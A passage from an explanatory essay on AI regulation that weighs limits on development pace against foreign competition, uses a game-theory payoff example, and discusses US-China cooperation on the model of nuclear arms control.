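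This criticism is a good reason to publish the criteria for approval, let developers appeal, and keep companies from judging their rivals' models. It does not justify rejecting every limit on pace, since companies may gain from a rule simply because it ends a race. A rule is more suspicious if it lets leading companies keep developing at the same speed while newcomers wait for permission.

### Rivals in other countries

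A national rule may fail to stop a race if foreign developers can ignore it. The Center for American Progress says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead in advanced AI, but Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also build leading models. Choi and colleagues consider foreign competition a major obstacle to regulation.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma with an imperfect test, suppose one firm is foreign and a rule requires only the domestic firm to wait. The domestic firm's expected payoff falls from 0.10 to 0.04, while the foreign firm's rises to 0.16. If domestic customers can use the foreign model instead, the rule prevents no harm in the first period, because an unsafe foreign model reaches just as many people.

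A deployment rule can avoid this problem at home by covering every model sold in the country, wherever its developer is based. But the domestic firm may still lose customers abroad, and foreign criminals may still use an unsafe model to attack victims in the country. Limits on development are harder to apply to foreign companies, because a regulator cannot inspect their computers without help from their governments.

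Foreign competition is a stronger argument against a long pause than against a short delay. Domestic developers that are well ahead can spend a few months on tests without losing the lead, but the same delay may put them behind if they are level with their rivals. A government would therefore need to know how large the lead is, and companies that oppose regulation have reason to understate it.

Choi and colleagues suggest that the United States and China may have to cooperate, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to manage the risks of nuclear weapons. Fudenberg and Koh think their model of rival firms may also apply to the two countries. If so, an agreement would depend on whether each country could quickly detect that the other had resumed racing. That would be difficult if developers could hide their most advanced models.
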